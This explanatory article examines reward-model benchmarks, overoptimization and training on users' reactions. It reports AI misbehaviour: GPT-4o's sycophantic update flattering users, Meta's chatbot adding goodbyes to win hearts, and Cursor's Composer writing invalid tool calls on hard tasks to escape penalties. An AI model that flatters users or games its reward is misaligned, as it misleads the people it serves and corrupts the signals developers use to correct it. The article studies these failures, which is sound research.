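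Some of the shared mistakes were easy to see. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of responses were lists, and lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. After reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's responses were lists, even when the reward was the average score of an ensemble of five reward models. Ensembles did help overall. In best-of-64 sampling, summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat the original policy's 85% of the time, compared with 90% for an ensemble of models from different copies. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains formally why shared mistakes remain. As an ensemble grows, it converges on the policy that is best for the average reward, including any bias that all its members have.

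### Does a better benchmark score mean better training?

If reward models that look equal on test data can behave so differently, developers need to know whether benchmarks are a useful guide. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. For most prompts, the reward model must give its highest score to the one good response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers.

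The benchmark score predicts well how a reward model will perform in best-of-n sampling. The team used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from one policy, an early 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. The correlation between the benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87 across several tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction-following.

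The result was very different for reinforcement learning. The team used PPO to train the same policy against 17 of the reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward model built from | Fitted to | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu preference data, with or without other data | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
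| Tülu 3 8B | Other preference data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu preference data, with or without other data | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu preference data with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the reward models that the team had deliberately spoiled, but it stopped being useful above a score of about 50. Nine reward models whose scores spanned almost 20 points produced nearly identical policies, and the three with the highest scores produced some of the worst. Without the spoiled models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about −0.7. The three Llama-based models were also the best in the table at choosing among 16 responses, so they were not simply bad at ranking this policy's initial output.

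Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same line of models as the policy, and that its training prompts should resemble those used in reinforcement learning. The mismatch they tested was fairly small, since Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a pretrained model and differ only in their post-training. They did not run PPO with reward models from an unrelated family, such as Qwen, because different tokenizers make this complicated. They do not establish why the small mismatch does so much harm. One possible reason is that best-of-16 sampling stays close to the original policy, at a KL divergence of at most 1.8, while PPO can move much further. The table reports the best checkpoint from each run, so it does not show how far quality fell afterwards.

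*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported a similar reversal. Among top reward models, higher scores on the first version of RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. A benchmark can therefore rule out a bad reward model, but choosing between good ones requires a trial training run with the actual policy.

### Have larger reward models reduced the effect?

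Larger reward models have generally raised the peak and delayed the decline, but experiments up to late 2026 still show overoptimization. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that larger proxies lead to higher gold scores and that, with DPO-like methods, a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimizes less than one with 1 billion.

More data brings smaller and smaller improvements. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-reward experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with each proxy. This score grew roughly as √(log M), which increases by only 40% when M increases 500-fold over this range.

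They also derive this relationship from a simple model in which response qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution. If K is the permitted KL divergence, the possible improvement grows roughly as the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller. Letting the policy move further therefore helps only until K reaches log M, and collecting ten times as many comparisons raises log M by just 2.3. The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth, because for the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. They selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy, so their results do not cover the larger shifts that reinforcement learning can produce.

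Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies on creative writing. Their gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained to predict which of two Reddit stories received more votes. It was correct for 79% of held-out pairs. It labelled the data for smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, that give verdicts in words. At each step the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, a judge chose between them, and DPO updated the policy. The gold model then compared stories from different stages of training, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings.

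Larger judges gave better results, even when they were larger than the policy. When a 4-billion-parameter policy was trained with judges that gave only a verdict, its highest rating was 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,549 with an 8-billion one and 1,719 with a 14-billion one. On the usual Elo scale, the 231-point gap between the first and last means the higher-rated policy would win about 79% of comparisons. All three runs peaked in the last 40 of about 460 steps, so the experiment shows little about what happens after the peak.

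Other runs clearly declined, including some with judges that wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. With a 4-billion-parameter judge of this kind, a policy of the same size climbed to 803 on a separate set of ratings but had fallen to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with a version of the same judge that had not been fine-tuned had reached 542 by the same step. Larger policies also declined sooner with this kind of judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320. This differs from the 2022 finding that policy size made little difference, which rested on only two sizes.

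Accuracy on a fixed test again predicted policy quality poorly. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often at every size, yet judges that gave only a verdict trained better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. In another test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. The team also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the matched comparisons do not show that reasoning itself made the policies worse.

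The comparison also depends on the gold model, which gives only a verdict and comes from the same Qwen3 family as the judges. Raychev and colleagues used a different and much larger Qwen3 model to compare the best stories from the two kinds of training. It chose the story from training with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is consistent with no difference. In one of the runs that the gold model rated well, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line. The gold model could not detect this repetition across prompts because it compares only two stories at a time.

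## Why have reward models trained on chat logs had mixed success?

Reward models are most reliable when their training data resemble the questions users ask and the responses the policy gives. Chat logs contain more of both than paid annotation can provide, but they lack labels. Users often react to a response in their next message, and developers have tried to turn these reactions into labels.

### How a follow-up message becomes a label

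Suppose the person deciding whether to move closer to an ailing parent reads a chatbot's advice and replies, "You forgot that I'd lose my pension." This message is evidence that the response left something out, even though nobody asked the user to rate it. To turn it into a label, a developer shows a language model the request, the response and the user's reply, and asks how satisfied the user seems to have been.

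Most of this research uses WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in exchange for sharing their logs. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), its first million conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024. In *WILDREWARD* (2026), Peng, Qi and colleagues used a later, larger release to train a reward model of the same name without annotated preference pairs.

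They began by having gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, sort 10,000 follow-up messages. About 82% expressed no clear opinion of the previous response, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. When the team read a sample, 86% of the neutral messages turned out to be unrelated new requests. The rest were related questions, which might hint at approval. For the full dataset they used five levels of satisfaction:

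| Level | Example of a follow-up message | Training label |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "You didn't answer my question." | 1 |
| Error correction | "I asked for Python, not C++." | 2 |
| Neutral ambiguity | "Okay, next question." | Left out |
| Positive engagement | "Interesting, then what happens if we scale it?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

Two filters then changed some of the labels. The first, meant to catch hidden approval, relabelled a neutral message as positive if it closely resembled a positive one within two turns of it. This added about 12,310 positive examples, a 29% increase. The second corrected 572 cases where a response had been wrongly labelled bad because the user complained when the model declined a harmful request. Dropping the remaining neutral messages left about 186,000 labelled responses.

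Based on these figures, around 29% of the final labels are positive. Only about one in 18 clear reactions in the first sample was positive, so most of the positive labels must depend on the broader definition of approval. When a message is unclear, the instructions also allow the labelling model to judge the response itself, marking a good one as positive engagement and a poor one as a rejection. Some labels therefore record a language model's opinion rather than the user's, and Peng and colleagues do not say how many.

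A later check suggests that the number could be large. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had another language model, Qwen3-32B, relabel 30,000 reactions from this dataset. It labelled about half of them unclear, and its labels for whether the user approved matched the originals 81% of the time. Kongsilp's instructions encouraged the model to abstain when in doubt, so some of the disagreement comes from the two labellers applying different standards of evidence.

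### Training on one response at a time

The Bradley-Terry formula compares two responses to the same prompt, but a chat log usually contains only one. Peng and colleagues used ordinal regression instead, which learns from labels that have an order. For each response x, the reward model estimates the probability that its label y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss is

loss = −Σ log(probability given to the correct answer to "is y > k?"), for k = 1, 2, 3

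and the reward is

R(x) = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

Suppose the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, which gives a reward of 2.6. If the user's reaction was positive engagement, the correct answers are yes, yes and no, and the loss is 0.72. If the user rejected the response, all three correct answers are no, and the loss is 3.32. The loss makes no assumption about how much better one level is than the next, although the reward counts each step as one point.

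This reward has a fixed scale, unlike a Bradley-Terry score. A score of 3.5 means that the predicted reaction falls between positive engagement and explicit satisfaction, whatever the prompt. A developer could use a single threshold to filter out poor responses to many prompts.

### WildReward's results

Peng and colleagues compared the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of WildReward with eight conventional reward models. The table gives the accuracy of the larger version and of the best conventional model on each test.

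| Test | WildReward 8B | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 95.1% |
| RM-Bench Easy | 83.5% | 92.2% |
| RM-Bench Normal | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 70.2% |

WildReward is well behind on RewardBench but clearly ahead on RM-Bench Hard, which tests whether a reward model can ignore superficial features such as length and style. Peng and colleagues suggest that it leads there because users complain about answers that are long but wrong. That is plausible, but the lead could also come from WildReward's newer base model, Qwen3, since many of its competitors use Llama 3 or Gemma 2. To separate the effect of the data, someone would have to train the same Qwen3 model on ordinary preference pairs. WildReward also does not lead at predicting human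 preferences, which is what its training data should be best for.

Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. At each step the model wrote eight responses to a prompt, WildReward picked the best and the worst, and DPO updated the model. The average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, was used instead. When they generated all the responses before training began, the average reached only 58.6. They attribute this to distribution shift, but in that run they also generated four responses per prompt instead of eight, which gives a weaker contrast between best and worst. They did not try PPO or GRPO because of the cost, so it is unclear how well WildReward would work under stronger optimisation.

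### The effect of 572 labels

The 572 corrected refusals are only 0.3% of the dataset. To measure their effect, the team retrained the 4-billion-parameter version without the correction. They then tested it on RM-Bench pairs where the reward model should prefer a refusal to a sensitive request, and on pairs where it should prefer a helpful answer to a harmless request.

| Training data | Prefers correct refusals | Prefers helpful answers to harmless requests |
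|---|---|---|
| Both filters | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| No search for hidden approval | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| No refusal correction | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Neither filter | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Without the correction, the reward model nearly always scores an answer above a refusal, whether or not the request is dangerous. Guessing would score 50% on both tests, so its 28.5% on sensitive requests means it has learned the wrong rule for them. The correction lowers the score on harmless requests by 25 points but raises it on sensitive ones by 62, so the reward model has not simply switched from always favoring answers to always favoring refusals.

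So few labels can matter this much because refusals are rare. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that fewer than 1% of sampled WildChat responses were refusals. At that rate, 186,000 examples would include fewer than 1,900 refusals, and 572 wrong labels would affect at least 30% of them. An average error rate for the whole dataset would not show this. Exponential reweighting could then make compliance with dangerous requests much more common during policy training.

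### Training directly on what users complain about

Other teams have used the content of complaints to write better responses, without training a new reward model. Their results help show how much useful information the logs contain.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to do this with WildChat. It used GPT-4 to look for nine signs of satisfaction, such as praise, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. About 12.8% of the multi-turn conversations contained at least one of these signs. In one version of the dataset, the response that caused the dissatisfaction became the rejected response in a preference pair, and GPT-4 summarised what the user wanted and wrote the preferred response. In another version, the model about to be trained wrote both responses and was given the summary for only one of them.

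Fine-tuning on these pairs improved three small models substantially. For example, Phi 3's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 24.3% to 34.9%. But it also rose to 32.5% with pairs that GPT-4 wrote and ranked for prompts from an ordinary dataset, without any user feedback. When GPT-4 wrote the responses, Phi 3 and Llama 3 scored about two points higher with the logs than with the ordinary dataset, and Qwen 2 scored one point lower. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning from GPT-4.

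Liu and colleagues designed their experiment to isolate the value of the complaint. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrote responses that users had complained about. In one condition it saw the old response and the complaint, and in the other it saw only the original request. They also had it answer requests from randomly chosen conversations. They then fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 responses of each kind. These are the results with WildChat:

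| Training responses | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests with complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests with complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

MT-Bench uses short questions that researchers wrote, which average 92 tokens. WildBench uses real user requests, which average about 500 tokens. Seeing the complaint helped on the short questions but hurt on the long requests, where Vicuna did worse than before training.

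Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in how completely the prompt specifies the task. A short question leaves much unsaid, so it helps to learn what users typically want. A long request usually states the user's requirements, and a model that has learned to guess at unstated ones may follow the stated ones less closely. The training setup makes this likely, because the model learns to answer the original request with the new response, which addresses a complaint the user made only later.

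In an example from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. A vegan recipe is right for this user, but the model shouldn't learn that everyone who asks for a pasta recipe wants a vegan one. The team had a language model check feedback from real conversations, and it judged that only 47.9% should apply to all users who ask the same question.

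They also argue that automatic judges undervalue feedback. They had models revise real responses with and without the user's comment. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it. For a small model, the rates were 53% and 26%. But when only the revision made with the comment fixed the problem, a strong judge chose that revision just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. The judge tended to miss the problems that models could not fix without the comment.

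This could explain part of Liu and colleagues' result, because a language model also scored their tests. It does not easily explain why feedback helped on one benchmark and hurt on the other, since the same judge scored both. The fix rates for real conversations are also somewhat doubtful, because a second automatic judge decided whether each problem was fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On artificial errors with a known correction, where kappa was 0.81, the benefit of feedback was just as clear.

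Better filtering also changes the outcome. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) describes RLHI (Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction). In one version, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrites its response using the user's complaint, and DPO trains it to prefer the rewrite. A judge preferred the trained model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones 52.0% of the time, compared with 46.3% when the rewrites ignored the complaint and 32.5% before training.

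This gain relied on filtering with an existing, conventional reward model, which discarded rewrites that scored lower than the original response, and on other quality checks. Jin and colleagues report improvements of 23.4 points on their test of user satisfaction and 17.7 on standard benchmarks with the filtering, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 points without it.

In the other version of RLHI, a language model summarises each user's past conversations, and the existing reward model uses this summary when it ranks new responses. Adding the summaries raised the personalisation score by 8.3 points over the same reward model without them, but made almost no difference on standard benchmarks. The trained model seems to have learned mainly what individual users like, and less about what makes a response good for everyone.

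### Few users say what they think

The lack of explicit feedback is the easiest problem to solve with more data. Even if only 1% of follow-up messages express approval, a million follow-ups include 10,000 that do. Ratings are rarer still. *UXBench* (2026) counts 65 clicks on "dislike" in 40,000 sessions with an AI assistant, but also 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. A large service can collect many examples of each.

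How often users appear to give feedback also depends on how feedback is defined. Jin and colleagues classified 26.5% of all WildChat user messages as new attempts with feedback. That is about 36% of follow-up messages, and twice the share of negative messages that Peng and colleagues found. Liu and colleagues read whole conversations and found feedback in more than half of the later messages. Their automatic labeller, a prompted GPT-4o-mini, detected only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. More data can make up for missed messages and random labelling errors.

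More data cannot recover opinions that users never express. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could detect users' self-reported dissatisfaction from the text of their messages. Guessing would score 17.8% on their measure, and the models scored at most 15 percentage points higher. Evidently, some unhappy users write nothing that reveals their dissatisfaction.

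### The users who react are not typical

WildChat includes only conversations from people who found the service and agreed to share them, and the labels come only from those who reacted. Shi and colleagues warn that their dataset may overrepresent dissatisfied users, who are about twice as likely to give written feedback.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, analyse this problem for actions such as copying a response. They assume that a user copies a response only if they like it and are also inclined to copy:

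P(copied) = P(liked) × P(user acts, given the prompt and response)

Suppose users like 80% of both factual answers and letters of advice, but copy half of the factual answers they like and only 5% of the letters they like. The logs will then show that users copied 40% of all factual answers and 4% of all letters. A reward model that treats every uncopied response as disliked will learn that factual answers are ten times as likely to please users, and training it on more logs will only reinforce this error.

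Wang and colleagues fit two models together, one for whether the user likes a response and one for whether they act. In simulations based on annotated datasets, this worked much better than treating silence as dislike. On one dataset, the reward model explained 52% of the variation in true preferences, up from 15%. But their proof that the method is unbiased assumes the method correctly estimates how likely each silent user is to be satisfied. The logs alone may not be enough to estimate this, since a copying rate of 4% could also mean that users like 5% of the letters and copy 80% of those.

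Outside information can help separate the two explanations. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) simulates thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and finds that their plain average differs from true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Using prior estimates of users' rating habits reduces the error to between 4 and 13 points. A developer could get such estimates by surveying a random sample of users, including those who normally don't leave ratings.

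Collecting data from more users also helps. With the same amount of data, Peng and colleagues got better reward models when the data came from ten times as many people. Jin and colleagues got better results with 1,268 users than with 10. Having more users reduces the influence of any one person's tastes, but it does not remove a bias that most of the people who react share.

### Users complain about good answers and praise bad ones

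Users sometimes complain about correct responses, as they did with the 572 refusals. They also praise bad ones. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that some users were thanking the model for answering a request it should have refused.

Politeness causes a similar problem. Kongsilp simulated users of a small shopping agent that trained every night on attempts its users seemed to approve of. When one version of the system treated "thank you so much for trying" as approval, three of five agents stopped buying anything after the first night, having learned from one to three such messages. A stricter version, which first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, avoided most of these errors.

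Interpreting users' reactions more accurately does not help when users cannot see whether the task succeeded. In another of Kongsilp's experiments, the agent handled bookings and orders for simulated customers who saw the conversation but not the company's database. The system interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures for which the customers had thanked the agent. The exact figures are a weak guide to real chatbots because the users were simulated and the models were very small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. But the problem is general, since users who ask medical or legal questions often cannot tell whether the answers are right.

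Collecting more logs does not fix these errors, because many users make the same ones. Developers can correct some of them with a separate check, such as the one for refusals, or by using only reactions from people who could see the outcome. The outcome of a letter of advice, however, may not be known for years.

### One response per prompt

When annotators compare two responses to the same question, the question's difficulty is the same for both, but chat logs lack this control. If hard mathematics questions usually draw complaints and requests for poems usually draw thanks, a reward model can predict many reactions from the prompt alone. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes this shortcut in reward models trained on ratings from a live product.

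Giving every response to a poem request the same bonus does no direct harm in training, because most methods compare responses to the same prompt and the bonus cancels out. The harm comes from features of the response that correlate with the prompt. For example, refusals mostly follow sensitive requests from users who are likely to complain, so a reward model may learn to penalize refusals themselves. WildReward's accuracy on pairs of responses shows that it learned more than which prompts please people, but its data still contain few direct comparisons.

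More logs would help if many users asked the same question and received different responses, which is realistic for common questions but not for long personal requests. Another solution is to generate a second response, as Shi and colleagues and Jin and colleagues did. This creates a pair, but no user has compared the two responses, and the second may not be better, as the method assumes. If a stronger model writes all the preferred responses, training may reinforce that model's style as well as the improvement the user wanted.

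*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes a method that needs neither a second response nor a reward model. It compares how probable the policy finds each token of its old response before and after it sees the user's reaction:

signal for a token = log π(token | prompt, reaction) − log π(token | prompt)

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. With the complaint in its context, the policy assigns the extra words a lower probability, so training discourages them. This gives more precise feedback than one score for the whole response. But the method still relies on the complaint being justified, so an unfair complaint about a refusal would wrongly discourage the refusal here too.

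### Logs from older models

Most responses in public logs come from models that are now years old. In the logs that Liu and colleagues studied, 54% of the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations were with Vicuna-13B, and the WildChat data came from 2023 versions of GPT. A reward model trained on these logs learns which of the old models' mistakes annoyed people. A newer policy makes fewer of those mistakes and more of others, such as subtle errors in a long and convincing argument. Ordinary preference data has the same distribution shift, but the shift can be much larger with chat logs.

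Replacing the old responses does not fully solve the problem. Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages from WildChat but had Llama 3.1 generate new responses. A complaint that ChatGPT had left out a date may make no sense if Llama included it. Filtering can remove some of these mismatches.

More logs from old models would improve estimates of how people reacted to those models, but would provide little information about a new policy's mistakes. Fresh logs would provide that information because they contain reactions to the policy's current responses. Liu and colleagues note that such logs are not publicly available for newer models. The companies that run chatbots do have them, and can collect more after every update.

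## What happened when companies trained on users' live reactions?

OpenAI, Meta and the code editor company Cursor have all trained models on users' reactions to their live products. Their data was fresher and far more plentiful than the data in any public chat log. The results depended heavily on which reaction they chose, from a thumbs-up for a whole answer to a keypress that accepts a few lines of code.

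### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT at the time. Users soon complained that it flattered them excessively. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

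According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

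A small change in weights can have a large effect. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering letter of advice one point below a frank one, while the thumbs reward scores it three points above. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the flattering letter is 0.6 points behind. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it is 0.2 points ahead. If the reference model writes both letters equally often and β = 0.1, the share of flattering letters rises from 0.2% to 88%. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

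OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the problem. Its evaluations of behaviour looked good, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a random group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive reactions. The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on users' immediate approval, so anything that won undeserved approval would have raised the reward and improved the test results.

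*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives a fuller account based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The version OpenAI launched had beaten several others in A/B tests, and its users were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. After the launch, OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

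Neither account mentions testing the update without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy the signal caused. Some of it predated the update. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and those include the March version that OpenAI had just restored.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Return visits would be a poor measure of long-term satisfaction, since the sycophantic version had already done well on them. Cheng and colleagues also found in their experiments that people were more willing to use a sycophantic model again. OpenAI's other changes address the problem more directly. It said it would test for sycophancy before each launch and let concerns about behaviour block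 a release even when A/B results were good.

### Meta's "Love" reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold on a response to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a response would receive a heart. They chose this signal partly because new users who gave more hearts were more likely to be active a week later. Only about 0.1% of responses get a heart, so they oversampled responses with hearts to make up 10% of the million training examples.

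The team combined this Love reward with two conventional reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, each with its own set of prompts. They started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For each prompt, the model generated four responses, and training reinforced the best one, with a KL penalty. The team trained three versions that differed only in the weight of the Love reward, then tested each on at least a million live prompts.

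| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of Love reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 responses. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 19% to 37%, well above zero. The moderate version's interval is 1% to 19%, so its true gain could be very small. Both versions scored lower on helpfulness.

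The farewells are a clear case of reward hacking. People often leave a heart when they finish a conversation, and responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. After training, both Love-optimised versions asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the aggressive one repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. But if responses containing "bye" were still twice as likely as average to get a heart, the extra goodbyes would explain only about two points of the 28% increase in hearts. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, since hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

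The reward model continued to predict hearts fairly well. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, both within the margins of error of the live results. Fresh reactions could still have corrected some mistakes, such as high scores for goodbyes in the middle of a conversation. They would probably have improved helpfulness less, because hearts are a weak measure of it. Han and colleagues also found that the Love reward model was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones.

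Meta used reactions more cautiously in its later work on chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* describes reward models that predict whether a user will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, and calls them unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. Users tend to give a thumbs-up to the final answer and not to a clarifying question that came before it, so the reward model learns to favor long answers over clarifying questions. Users also give a thumbs-up to flattering goodbyes. The team therefore used these models only to help choose responses for the policy to imitate, and took its main reward from trained annotators' comparisons.

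Training on users' reactions can also go too far. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement, but version 12 barely changed how often people used the product and reduced how much active users did by 2.9%. The reward model had scored version 12 above its predecessor on 70.7% of user conversations, an unusually high figure, but on only 43.7% of internal test conversations. The team now treats a large gap between these two win rates as a warning and aims to keep the rate on user conversations below 65%.

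### Cursor's code suggestions

Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. It handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor trains the model directly on whether programmers accept its suggestions, without a reward model.

A suggestion that the programmer doesn't want is a distraction, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. A reward of 1 for an accepted suggestion and 0 for everything else would not teach this, because a bad suggestion would cost nothing. The reward has to make a suggestion worthwhile only if its chance of acceptance, p, is above some threshold t. One way to do this is to give 1 − t for an accepted suggestion, −t for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The average reward for showing a suggestion is then

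p × (1 − t) − (1 − p) × t = p − t

With a 25% threshold, an accepted suggestion gets a reward of 0.75 and a rejected one gets −0.25, so the average reward is p − 0.25, where p is the chance of acceptance. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, while one with a 10% chance has an average of −0.15. Without requiring the model to state a probability, training makes it more likely to show suggestions with a positive average reward and to stay silent otherwise.

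In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a competing product, used a separate small model to decide whether to show a suggestion. The model had 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing when the score fell below 15%. Cursor's method decides when to show suggestions and also changes the suggestions themselves. Its real reward is more complicated than the example and also depends on the size of the suggestion. Otherwise, completing a bracket would earn the same reward as completing a function.

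The update works as it did for the prime-number question, except that the rewards come from programmers' decisions. The gradient is correct only if the current policy made the suggestions, so Cursor releases the new model to users and collects new decisions before the next step. Releasing the model and collecting the decisions takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model mostly dropped suggestions that people did not want. For example, if users had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 and still accept about 30, but reject 49 instead of 70.

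Code completion suits this kind of training because the programmer sees a short piece of code, usually knows what should come next and decides at once whether to accept it. But accepted code may still contain a bug that only appears later.

### Retraining a coding agent every five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands to complete a whole task. Most of its reinforcement learning takes place in copies of software projects, with the same tools it has in the real product. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the reward covers coding style and communication as well as whether the code works, and includes penalties for habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. The team sometimes added rewards during training after it noticed problems such as long reasoning in code comments.

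A simulated project can closely reproduce a programmer's computer but not the programmer, so the model trains under different conditions from those in which people use it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues call this a train-test mismatch in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Another model could play the user, but its mistakes would create another mismatch. In March 2026, Cursor described avoiding these mismatches by also training Composer on interactions with real users.

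Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from conversations with the current version. Cursor converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no serious regression. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data are on-policy. Older data would increase the risk of overoptimization. Jackson and colleagues say the rewards are still noisy and that each update needs a large batch.

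In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%. These are modest improvements in things programmers care about. But Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and faster responses alone might have made some users happier. The tests also do not compare training on fresh data with the same amount of training on older data, so they do not show how much the short training cycle contributed.

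Composer also found two ways to exploit the reward. The first involved tool calls, which Composer has to write in a set format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid call, so training made failed attempts at hard tasks less likely but never made invalid calls less likely. Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks where it would probably fail. Cursor stopped this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

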